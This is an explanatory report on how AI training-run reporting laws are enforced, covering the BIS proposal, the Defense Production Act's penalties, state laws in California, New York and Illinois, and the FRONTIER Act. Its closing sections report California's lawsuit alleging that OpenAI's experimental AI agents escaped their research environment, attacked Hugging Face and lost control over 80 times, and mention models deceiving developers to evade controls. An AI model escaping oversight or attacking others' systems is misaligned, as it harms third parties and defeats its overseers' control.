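# Penalties and enforcement for AI training-run reporting laws

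## What would a reporting law ask of AI developers, and how could they break it?

A training-run reporting law requires the companies that build the most powerful AI systems to tell the government how much computation they use, where it happens, who holds the finished model and what safety tests have found. The argument for such a law is that officials cannot judge or prepare for a system if they do not know that somebody is building it. The United States came close to a national reporting duty in 2024 but then abandoned the order behind it. California and New York have since passed narrower laws, the European Union has its own reporting duty, and a federal bill is before Congress. The effectiveness of a reporting duty depends on the consequences for companies that ignore it, and it is not obvious what penalty would deter companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

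### Training runs, operations and clusters

An AI model is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. A training run is the computation that sets them. Chips pass text, images or other data through the model, measure how far its output is from the target, adjust the numbers slightly and repeat the process, often for months.

Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) defines a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers", which in practice mostly means one addition or one multiplication. FLOP is a total for the whole run, unlike a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second. A common approximation is that training takes six operations per parameter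 for each token (a word or fragment of a word) in the training data. A model with a trillion parameters, trained on 17 trillion tokens, therefore takes about 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros.

That figure, 10^26, is the usual American threshold for a "frontier" model. Lawmakers like computation as a trigger because a company must book its chips in advance, so it knows roughly how large a run will be before it starts, while nobody knows for certain what a model can do until it exists. But computation is only a proxy for danger, because better algorithms can produce the same abilities from a smaller run.

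A computing cluster is a set of networked chips that can work together on one run. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, also proposed a reporting threshold for clusters in the Federal Register (2024). It covers clusters with network links faster than 300 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at exactly that speed would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations. No cluster runs at its theoretical maximum for long, and at 40 percent of it the same work takes about 29 days. Reaching the threshold takes around 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, counted at the 16-bit precision common in training. The two thresholds are reasonably consistent, since a reportable cluster could finish a reportable run in about a month.

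### The rule BIS proposed in 2024

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from AI developers. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began with a one-time mandatory survey in January 2024. In September it proposed making the reporting an ongoing requirement, and that proposal is still the most detailed American model for a training-run reporting law.

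The duty would have fallen on any "covered U.S. person": citizens and permanent residents, anyone in the country, and any organization formed under American law, including its foreign branches. They would have had to report any training run of more than 10^26 operations that they conducted or planned to conduct within six months. They would also have had to report acquiring, developing or coming to possess a computing cluster above the threshold for clusters, so a cloud company would have had to report such clusters even if it trained no models itself.

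By the 15th of April, July, October and January, the company would email BIS a notice of the activities it planned for the following six months. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. It would have 14 days to resubmit incomplete answers and seven days to respond if BIS wanted something clarified. The questions had to cover the training and the security around it, who owned and held the model's weights, the results of red-team tests (structured attempts to find a system's flaws and dangerous abilities), and anything else bearing on safety or national security. BIS promised to keep the answers confidential.

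Complying with the rule would have cost little. BIS estimated the burden at 5,000 hours a year across all respondents, and it thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time. Even if one company had borne all those hours, the expense would have been trivial compared with the cost of a frontier run. A developer would more plausibly have broken the rule to protect a secret, or to avoid awkward questions about a model still in training, than to save on paperwork.

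The drafting left room for argument about what companies had to report, and a penalty needs a clear duty behind it. BIS set its threshold per run and defined training to include later fine-tuning, but did not say how to add up successive runs on the same model. It also did not specify the numerical precision for rating a cluster's speed, although many chips perform about twice as many operations per second at 8 bits as at 16. The preamble refers to activities that occurred during the quarter as well as planned ones, but the operative paragraph on the contents of a notice mentions only activities planned for the next six months. A company that decided on a run in late April and finished it by early July could have claimed that neither the notice before the run nor the one after it had to mention it. That argument would probably have failed, because the duty also covered anyone who "engages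 in" such a run, but a good statute would not leave room for it.

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, before BIS had issued a final rule to carry it out. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) shows that the agency's spring 2025 agenda still listed the proposal under "Final Rule Stage", but an agenda entry is not binding. BIS had relied for its authority on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute with modest penalties of its own.

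### Reporting a run and reporting on safety

The BIS proposal called for reports on the computation itself. Most of the laws that followed use computation to determine which companies they cover, and those companies must then publish documents about safety or submit them to the government.

Europe has a reporting duty similar to the BIS one. Under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American figure, is presumed capable enough to pose "systemic risk". Article 52 requires the provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition or of it becoming known that it will, so the deadline can start running before training ends. The provider may argue in its notice that the model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. If the Commission learns of a model that should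 have been reported but wasn't, it can designate the model itself. The duty has applied since August 2025, and it covers American developers that place their models on the European market. These developers already have to count their training computation and report it to a regulator, which weakens any claim that a similar American duty would be unworkable.

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, uses the 10^26 threshold only to define who is covered. Developers above it must publish a transparency report when they release a new model, and must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and regularly send the state summaries of the risks they see in using their models internally. These summaries are the closest the law comes to requiring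 notice of an unreleased model, and it doesn't require developers to announce a training run before it begins.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, closely follows California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and requires large developers to register. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, which covers the federal bill she co-wrote, groups both laws with Illinois's SB 315 as "closely related" statutes on frontier safety. At the end of 2026, a company in California can start a training run of any size without telling a state or federal official. It has to make disclosures only later, at release or after something has gone wrong.

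### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal proposal would do little to change that. Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, with five original cosponsors, including Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier carries the duties of those below it (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

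| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties the tier adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Transparency report with each new or substantially modified model; critical safety incidents reported within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending | Published safety framework; annual outside audit; registration; summaries of risk from internal use, normally every three months |
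| Very large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending | Continuing assessment by a federally licensed verification organization, with a report at least every six months |

The bill counts computation more carefully than BIS did. It adds any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification to the original run, so a developer could not stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages.

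Registration under the bill would not require a developer to declare its training runs or clusters. A large developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file at the Commerce Department, but the statement would list only the company's names and offices, its principal owners and three points of contact. The company would have to renew it every year and pay a fee, or face a separate daily fine. The bill has no counterpart to the BIS notice of planned runs. Another section would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, even though nobody would have been required to tell the Secretary about the run. For the very largest companies, the verification organizations might fill this gap, since they would have access to unredacted records. A newer company that had spent less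 than $1 billion would have neither a verifier nor a registration, even if it were carrying out an enormous run.

In early December 2026 the FRONTIER Act is still a bill. It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and in September Obernolte was hoping for a hearing in November and perhaps a floor vote on a combined package in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). It had 11 cosponsors by mid-November (Crowell & Moring, 2026, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*). Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and will take control in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not signed on to her changes. Her version would override only state laws that are less strict than the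 federal one. It would also widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that help to build their successors with little human involvement. If the bill has not passed when this Congress ends in early January, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Five ways to break the duty

A developer can break a reporting law by failing to report, reporting late, leaving out required information, giving false information or refusing access. The type of breach matters for enforcement because some are easy to detect and others leave almost no evidence.

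A company could break the law by **silence**, training above the threshold and filing nothing. This is the hardest breach to detect, because there is no document to check. BIS's partial answer would have required a company that had filed a notice to confirm in each of the next seven quarters that it had nothing new to report, so a later silence would have shown up as a missing email. That would not help with a company that never filed. Deterring silence requires a civil penalty large enough to make up for the low chance of discovery, together with rewards for employees who come forward.

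A developer could break the law by reporting late. The government can prove this with little more than the due date and the filing date, and a suitable penalty is one that grows each day until the report arrives. Delay can still defeat the law's purpose, because notice of a planned run is worth little once the run is over. Deadlines are harder to enforce for incident reports than for quarterly notices. Under the FRONTIER Act, the 72-hour reporting period would start when a developer learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so the parties would soon be arguing about who knew what and when.

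**Omission.** A company might report its main training run but leave out the reinforcement learning that followed, or disclose only one of its two clusters. It might also redact too much. The FRONTIER Act would allow redactions to protect trade secrets, security and public safety, but the developer would have to justify them, keep the redacted material for at least five years and send the Commerce Department an unredacted copy. BIS could have demanded a corrected filing within 14 days, but only after noticing that something was missing. To find omissions, the government needs the records behind the report, which it gets through audits and administrative subpoenas (an agency's own demands for documents or testimony).

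A developer that deliberately lies in a report can face criminal prosecution, but most of the difficulty is in proving that the lie was deliberate. Training computation is estimated, and two honest engineers can reach somewhat different totals depending on whether they count failed runs or repeated calculations. Near the reporting threshold, that difference determines whether the company has to report at all. The FRONTIER Act bans only knowingly false statements in transparency reports, and it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A statute that prescribed a counting method would leave less room for that defense.

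**Refusal of access.** A developer may file every document on time but keep inspectors away from the logs, staff or machines that would confirm what it filed. More fines may not help if the company values its secrets above the money. An injunction is stronger because it is a court order, and a judge can hold a company that disobeys it in contempt. Refusal can also be partial. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer would owe its auditor timely access to records, personnel and systems, but it could require the auditor to read everything on site and could restrict note-taking. The licensed verifiers of the very largest developers would have to describe any material limit on their access in their reports to the Commerce Department, which would help the government see where it might need to take legal action.

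## Why was the Defense Production Act too weak to enforce AI reporting?

The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110 relied on a statute from the Korean War. *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (U.S. Congress, 1950) gave the President powers to steer private industry for national defense, including a broad power to demand information from companies. But the government has only weak means of enforcing those demands. If a company doesn't answer, the government can ask a court for an order or prosecute a misdemeanor, but it cannot impose a civil penalty. The Act sets the fine at $10,000. A general sentencing law raises the usual limit for a company to $200,000, which is one millionth of the value of a company worth $200 billion.

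### From a demand to contempt of court

Section 705 of the Act (50 U.S.C. 4555) lets the President, or an agency acting for him, obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The agency can require reports, make companies keep records, inspect their books and premises, and take sworn testimony. The information must serve the enforcement or administration of the Act. Administration includes studying whether American industry can support national defense. An official must first define the scope and purpose of the inquiry, and the government must check that no federal agency already has adequate data. Neither condition would have delayed BIS for long, since no other agency was collecting figures on training runs.

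If a developer ignored a reporting deadline, BIS would probably write to the company first and then issue an administrative subpoena. BIS could not enforce the subpoena alone, because the Attorney General controls all litigation under the Act. It would have to persuade the Justice Department to apply to a federal district court, where a judge could order the company to testify or produce documents. If the company disobeyed that order, the court could punish it for contempt. The $10,000 limit does not apply to contempt, so the judge could impose a large daily fine until the company complied.

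But a company reaches that point only if it defies a judge. It could ignore the deadline and the letter, contest the subpoena, and hand over the documents after losing. It would then owe nothing for the delay unless prosecutors charged the original failure as a crime. A reportable run might take only a month, so the training could well be over before the first hearing.

Subpoenas also work poorly for some breaches. Section 705 lets the court order testimony and the production of documents, but a company that never wrote a notice of its planned training runs has no notice to produce, and a data center inspection isn't a document. For both, the government would do better to use its separate power in section 706.

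### An injunction to file the report

Section 706 (50 U.S.C. 4556) lets the government ask a court for an injunction or a compliance order against anyone who "has engaged or is about to engage" in a violation. The government does not have to post a bond or prove the company's state of mind. This was probably the Act's best tool for a training run that had not started, since a court can issue a temporary restraining order within days if the matter is urgent enough.

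The section also provides that a court "shall" grant an order once the government shows a violation, but judges can still refuse. The Supreme Court held this in *Hecht Co. v. Bowles* (1944), interpreting almost the same sentence in the Emergency Price Control Act of 1942. Hecht, a Washington department store, had broken the price rules by mistake, corrected its errors and tightened its controls. A developer that filed three weeks late, apologized and appointed a compliance officer could make much the same argument.

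An injunction has two further limits. The BIS proposal required developers to report their training runs but did not forbid any run, so a court enforcing it would probably have ordered the company to file a report and let the training continue. The government also has to know about a run before it can seek an injunction, so section 706 does little about a company that conceals one.

### Why "willfully" matters

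Under section 705, a person who "willfully fails to perform any act required" by the section or by a rule under it faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to one year in prison, or both. In federal criminal law, "willfully" usually means that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful, as the Supreme Court explained in *Bryan v. United States* (1998). For some technical offenses, the Court has required prosecutors to show that the defendant knew of the specific legal duty being broken, as in *Cheek v. United States* (1991), a tax case. Which standard a court would apply to AI reporting is uncertain, but a careful prosecutor would want proof that someone responsible at the company knew about the rule and decided not to follow it.

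Prosecutors would often have lacked proof of willfulness. An engineer might estimate a run at 9 × 10^25 operations when the true total was 1.1 × 10^26. The company would have broken its duty to report, but an honest mistake isn't willful. Gaps in BIS's drafting would also have helped the defense. A company whose lawyers sincerely read the quarterly notice as covering only future runs would have had a decent answer to a criminal charge, even if a court later rejected that reading. The easiest case to win would have been one in which an executive wrote "don't file this" in a message, but the government would probably have needed an insider to find that message.

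Criminal prosecution is poorly suited to late reports, even when the evidence is good. BIS would have to refer the case to the Justice Department, whose lawyers would weigh it against fraud and export cases with far larger stakes. If they took it, they would have to prove every element beyond a reasonable doubt. The developer would almost certainly file the report before trial, and a jury might wonder why the government was still pursuing it. Developers can foresee this, so the threat of prosecution does little to make them report on time.

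The criminal penalty does have some force. A company that sells to the government does not want a conviction, and an executive does not want even a small risk of prison. In February 2026 the Defense Secretary threatened to use the Act's much stronger power over contracts and production against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, thought that the criminal penalties would most likely lead a company resisting a formal order to comply under protest and immediately ask a court to block the order. Openly refusing a written order would be obvious and plainly deliberate, so this prediction applies less to a company that quietly leaves a cluster out of its report.

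BIS could not impose civil penalties, which would have given it an option between a reminder letter and a criminal trial. The government can usually prove a civil violation on the balance of probabilities, and Congress can drop the requirement of willfulness. An agency can charge a modest sum for a report that is a week late and a much larger one for a report that is a year late, and it can settle. Section 706 lets courts hear civil actions to enforce "any liability or duty" under the Act, but no provision sets a sum that a company owes for a missing report, and a judge cannot invent one.

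### Is $10,000 the whole exposure?

The maximum fine for violating section 705 of the Act has been higher than the $10,000 stated there since the 1980s, though critics often treat that figure as the most a company could pay. The general federal fines statute, 18 U.S.C. 3571, sets default maximums for every class of federal crime, and the court applies whichever limit is highest. A section 705 violation carries up to a year in prison, which makes it a Class A misdemeanor. For that class, the statute allows fines of up to $200,000 for an organization and $100,000 for an individual, provided nobody died. Congress can keep a lower limit for an offense only by expressly exempting it from the fines statute, and section 705 contains no such exemption.

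| Offender | Fine stated in section 705 | Usual maximum under 18 U.S.C. 3571 | Alternative maximum under 18 U.S.C. 3571 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organization | $10,000 | $200,000 | Twice the gross gain or loss from the offense |
| Individual | $10,000 | $100,000 | Twice the gross gain or loss from the offense |

These limits apply to each offense. Prosecutors could plausibly charge each missed quarterly notice as a separate crime, in which case a company that filed nothing for a year would face at most $800,000 in fines.

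Only the alternative maximum allows a large fine. If a prosecutor could prove that a company gained $50 million from its offense, the limit would rise to $100 million. But the paperwork a company avoids by not reporting a training run is worth very little. Even if one company had avoided all 5,000 hours a year that BIS expected the whole industry to spend, at $200 an hour it would have saved $1 million and faced a limit of $2 million. Secrecy might be worth much more, but its value is hard to estimate. Prosecutors also could not easily count the revenue from the finished model, because the BIS proposal did not require approval before training or release, so the company would have earned the same revenue if it had filed.

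Procedural rules make a large fine even less likely. Under *Southern Union Co. v. United States* (2012), a jury has to find any facts that raise the maximum criminal fine, so the government would have to prove the gain beyond a reasonable doubt. The judge can also set aside the alternative fine if calculating it would unduly complicate or prolong sentencing. The usual limit for a company is $200,000, which is 20 times what the critics claim but still too little to deter a frontier developer.

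### The legal doubt that discouraged prosecution

Rozenshtein recalls that Republicans called the Biden administration's use of the information power "overreach", but no court settled whether it was. The government had a reasonable textual argument, since section 705 expressly mentions reports and record-keeping. Skeptics could answer that a power to support defense production and study the industrial base does not cover permanent quarterly reporting by commercial AI companies.

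A company facing charges could ask the judge to dismiss them by arguing that the reporting rule went beyond the Act. If the judge agreed, other developers would have a strong reason to stop reporting, and the government would have risked the whole program for a fine of perhaps $200,000. A suit to enforce a subpoena carries the same legal risk, but the government gets the information if it wins. A sensible Justice Department would have started with subpoena suits and kept prosecution for a flagrant case.

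### What companies did in 2024

The only real test of these powers was the mandatory survey that BIS began in January 2024. Public records do not show how many developers received it, how many answered on time or how complete their answers were. They also show no refusals, subpoena suits or prosecutions.

Section 705 partly explains the lack of public information about compliance. It protects information that a company asks the government to keep confidential, and an official who willfully discloses it without authority faces the same criminal penalty as a company that willfully withholds a report. Outsiders would therefore be unable to tell whether a company had complied fully or only in part.

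The survey was also an easy test of compliance because it was a single request to a handful of prominent companies, several of which had already promised the White House in 2023 that they would share safety information. Section 707 of the Act also reduced the risk of answering by shielding companies from liability for what they do to comply with a rule or order, even if a court later finds it invalid. Even if the companies cooperated under these conditions, that would not show that a developer would keep reporting for years about training runs it badly wanted to hide.

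### Did Congress renew the Act, or change its penalties?

The Act has an expiry date, and Congress has lately been extending it a few months at a time. Congress let the September 30, 2025 deadline pass, then in November extended it to January 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). The annual defense bill extended it again, to September 30, 2026, according to the Service's February 2026 update.

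Congress renewed the Act again in a stopgap funding law, H.R. 6500, which President Trump signed in early September 2026. The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) lists defense production among the authorities the law extended. The text in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) leaves the penalties unchanged and moves the Act's expiration date from September 30 to December 11, 2026, which is days away as of early December.

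If the Act lapsed, it would be unclear whether the government could still demand information. Section 705 provides that the information power continues for two years after the Act ends, but the Act's expiry clause also covers section 705. The government could still pursue violations from before the lapse, because section 706 preserves those cases. But a company that ignored a new demand during the lapse could reasonably argue that it had no duty to comply, which would make willfulness even harder to prove.

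The House included a longer extension, through 2031, in its defense bill (Defense Daily, *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY '27 NDAA*). Congress had still not finished that bill at the end of October, according to Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026). A separate House bill, the *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), would raise the fine in section 705 from $10,000 to $100,000. In June, the House Rules Committee (2026) posted a proposed amendment to the defense bill that would make the same increase.

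The bill's tenfold increase in the maximum fine would change almost nothing, because the general fines statute already allows $100,000 for an individual and $200,000 for a company, and the higher limit would continue to apply. The bill would also narrow the President's power to demand information, from whatever he considers "necessary or appropriate" to only what is "necessary". It would not add a civil penalty.

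## What penalties do California, New York and Illinois set, and how have they been used?

California, New York and Illinois, the three states with frontier AI laws, each let the attorney general sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million. The maximum rises to $3 million for later violations in New York and Illinois. None of the penalty clauses provides for an injunction. The Defense Production Act, by contrast, gave the federal government injunctions and criminal fines but no civil penalty. The New York and Illinois laws do not take effect until January 1, 2027. California has sued one frontier developer, OpenAI, but it is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation under an older business law.

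### Which breaches can a state punish?

Under California's SB 53 (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*), a developer can be penalized for failing to publish or submit a "compliant document", making a false or misleading statement that the law prohibits, failing to report a critical safety incident, or violating its own safety framework. The amount depends on the severity of the violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it.

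New York's amended clause, *Section 1427* (New York Legislature, 2026), covers the same four breaches. Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly), adds a fifth, failing to have an outside auditor check compliance each year. Illinois will not require the audits or the safety framework until 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

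| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Who can owe the main penalty | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Maximum for a first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum for a later violation | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |
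| Punishable breaches | Missing or deficient documents, false statements, unreported incidents, breach of the developer's own framework | Same four | Same four, plus a missed audit |
| Separate daily penalty | None | $1,000 for a missing disclosure statement or uncorrected false information | Same |
| Injunction in the penalty clause | No | No | No |

These clauses are much easier to use than the criminal provision in the Defense Production Act. The attorney general does not have to show that a company acted willfully, and the word "compliant" means a report missing a required part can count as a violation. False statements are harder to punish, because California and Illinois exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

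Smaller frontier developers must publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents under all three laws, but the main penalties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A start-up could raise $5 billion from investors, train a very large model before it had much revenue, and fail to report an incident without owing these penalties. It would still be breaking the law, but the attorney general would need another statute to act.

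New York and Illinois also have a daily penalty for registration violations. Both states require a large developer to keep a current disclosure statement on file, much like the one proposed in the FRONTIER Act. If the statement is missing, the regulator can charge $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing, plus any unpaid fees. A full year without one would cost $365,000, which is less than 0.1 percent of the revenue of the smallest company that has to register, so the penalty is more like a license fee than a deterrent.

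The attorney general could probably add the main penalty on top of the daily charge. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) includes the disclosure statement among the documents whose absence can cost up to $1 million, and the Illinois text allows the daily charge "in addition to any other penalty". If so, a company with no earlier violations that ignored New York's registration rule for a year would owe at most about $1.365 million, plus the fees. Illinois's daily charge is open to dispute because it applies to anyone who operates a "large frontier model", a term the state's Act never defines.

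None of the three states requires advance notice of a training run, so a developer that keeps one secret owes no penalty until a later duty arises, such as the report at release. California and New York also don't require outside audits, so a developer owes no penalty there for refusing one. In Illinois, a developer that hired an auditor and then withheld records might owe the penalty for a missed audit, because the Act requires it to give the auditor access to whatever the audit reasonably requires.

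### Could an attorney general still get an injunction?

A fine of $1 million may not persuade a large developer to hand over an overdue report. A court order would be more useful, but SB 53's penalty section does not provide for one. California's Unfair Competition Law does allow injunctions against any "unlawful" business practice, and the state's courts have long accepted the breach of another statute as the unlawful act. The attorney general could therefore probably seek an SB 53 penalty and an order to file the report in the same case.

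It is less certain whether New York can obtain an injunction. The original RAISE Act, in the New York Legislature's *§ 1422* (2026), expressly allowed "injunctive or declaratory relief", but the amended clause omits those words. Executive Law section 63(12), a general statute, lets the attorney general ask a court to stop a business from breaking the law repeatedly or persistently. A developer would argue that lawmakers deliberately removed injunctions from the RAISE Act and that a general statute should not restore them. The attorney general could reply that the amendment does not prohibit injunctions, which seems the better argument. Even so, a single late filing might not count as repeated or persistent.

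Illinois left less room for that dispute because Section 30 of its Act preserves rights and remedies under existing law. SB 315 does not provide for injunctions, but that should not prevent the attorney general from seeking one under another statute that covers the conduct.

### How lawmakers cut the maximum penalties

California's first attempt was SB 1047, a 2024 bill that tied fines to the cost of the computing used in training and included an express power to seek injunctions. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting mainly that it singled out the largest models whether or not they were used in risky settings. He did not oppose penalties as such, writing that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable".

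SB 53 was a narrower bill, and lawmakers narrowed it further during negotiations. An earlier version had penalties of up to $10 million, tiered by the seriousness of the violation. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025), lawmakers cut the maximum to $1 million to address opponents' concerns. They also dropped the independent audits, raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million, and added the good-faith exception for false statements. Some kinds of safety incident would now count only if they caused actual harm, which mattered a great deal in 2026.

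After the cut, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, argued that $1 million was still excessive for what might be a paperwork error. They wanted enforcement to focus on material failures and companies to have at least 60 days to fix a violation before facing a penalty. They also thought a company might not have all the facts about an incident within 15 days.

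The penalty is capped at $1 million and must reflect the severity of the violation, so a missing contact address should cost very little. That weakens the complaint about paperwork errors. The proposed 60-day grace period would do no harm if it applied to correcting a list of supported languages, but for an incident report it could turn a 15-day deadline into a 75-day one. SB 53 already allows developers to amend an incident report as they learn more, which answers most of the concern about incomplete facts.

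Anthropic supported the bill. It told the committee that developers might otherwise have growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programs to compete, and that a common legal standard would let them compete while staying open about risks. This is a good argument for mandatory disclosure, but it depends on rivals taking the penalty seriously, because a company that reports carefully gets little protection if its competitor can ignore the law for $1 million.

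New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and she signed the amended version on March 27, 2026. The amendment cut the maximums to $1 million and $3 million.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* presents the lower penalties as part of a general alignment with SB 53, which could make it easier for companies to comply in several states. Easier compliance is a sensible reason to use the same definitions and reports but a poor one to cut the fines, since a company can follow two identical rules just as easily when one carries a larger penalty. The lower fines may have been a concession made to reach a deal. Pozza and colleagues note that the Trump administration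 was pressing at the time for a single federal law to replace differing state ones, which gave New York another reason to stay close to California.

The Illinois legislature adopted New York's reduced penalty amounts, and the reported dispute was mostly about audits. TechNet objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, according to the Daily Herald. Lawmakers responded by clarifying who could act as an auditor and what an audit should include, and by delaying the start until 2028. They also barred private citizens from suing under the Act.

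### California's case against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The case concerns a July attack on Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, escaped OpenAI's research environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. The agents were running on experimental models. The state alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards when training and experimenting with its models, and that it ignored or missed earlier signs that agents had escaped. By its own account, OpenAI learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told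 it about the attack.

The state also claims that the attack was part of a pattern. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more than it had made public. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that these are the company's own reports of lost control, not confirmed cyberattacks. The other alleged incidents include access to non-public data on Australian government websites in June and a compromise of OpenAI's internal systems.

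Bonta alleges that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about how safely it developed and tested its models, and by letting agents enter other organizations' systems without permission. He also alleges a public nuisance, which in California law means a harm that affects a community or a considerable number of people. On this claim, the state argues that the potential harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs any social value in unsafe testing.

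In its lawsuit against OpenAI, California is seeking an injunction, the return of money or property gained through unfair competition, and the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct. The injunction would require monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The state is also seeking a civil penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation.

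If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two companies, the penalty would be only $400,000. But courts can also count violations of this law in ways that produce much larger totals. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The penalty was $1,250 per violation, and the total was so large because the company had circulated so many misleading materials. The claim about OpenAI's public statements could therefore bring a far larger penalty than the claim about the incidents, depending on how the court counts violations.

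OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told NPR that the state seemed to be targeting one company for a problem that all the leading developers have found. He also told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their systems broke into places they should not have. That may help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry, but it does little to answer the claim that it misled the public about them. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

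The two sides also disagree about how far OpenAI cooperated with the investigation. Bonta's office served a subpoena on the company in late September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued less than seven weeks later. According to the complaint, OpenAI sent back "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages (The Vanguard USA, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, 2026). OpenAI maintains that it has engaged constructively. If the state's account is right, this is a recent example of a frontier developer resisting access to its records. SB 53 has no penalty for an inadequate answer to an investigator.

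### Why the case does not rest on SB 53

The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code section on public nuisance, but not SB 53, and press accounts describe only those two claims. SB 53 could still be part of the Unfair Competition Law claim, as one of the laws that made OpenAI's conduct "unlawful". But the state has asked for the $2,500 penalties in the Unfair Competition Law, not the $1 million penalties in SB 53.

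One likely reason is that Bonta wants a court to change how OpenAI tests its models and to take away its profits, and SB 53's penalty clause offers neither remedy. But he could have asked for SB 53 penalties as well, so the remedies alone do not explain his choice.

The definition of a critical safety incident may explain more. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but that term covers only events that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The attack on Hugging Face does not seem to have come close to either. OpenAI might have had to report it under another category, for models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk and happened outside a test designed to provoke it. On the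 known facts, the company may have had no duty to report the attack or most of the other 80 incidents. If so, limiting the definition to actual harm weakened the law more than cutting the fine did, because even a $10 million penalty cannot apply to a company that has not broken a rule.

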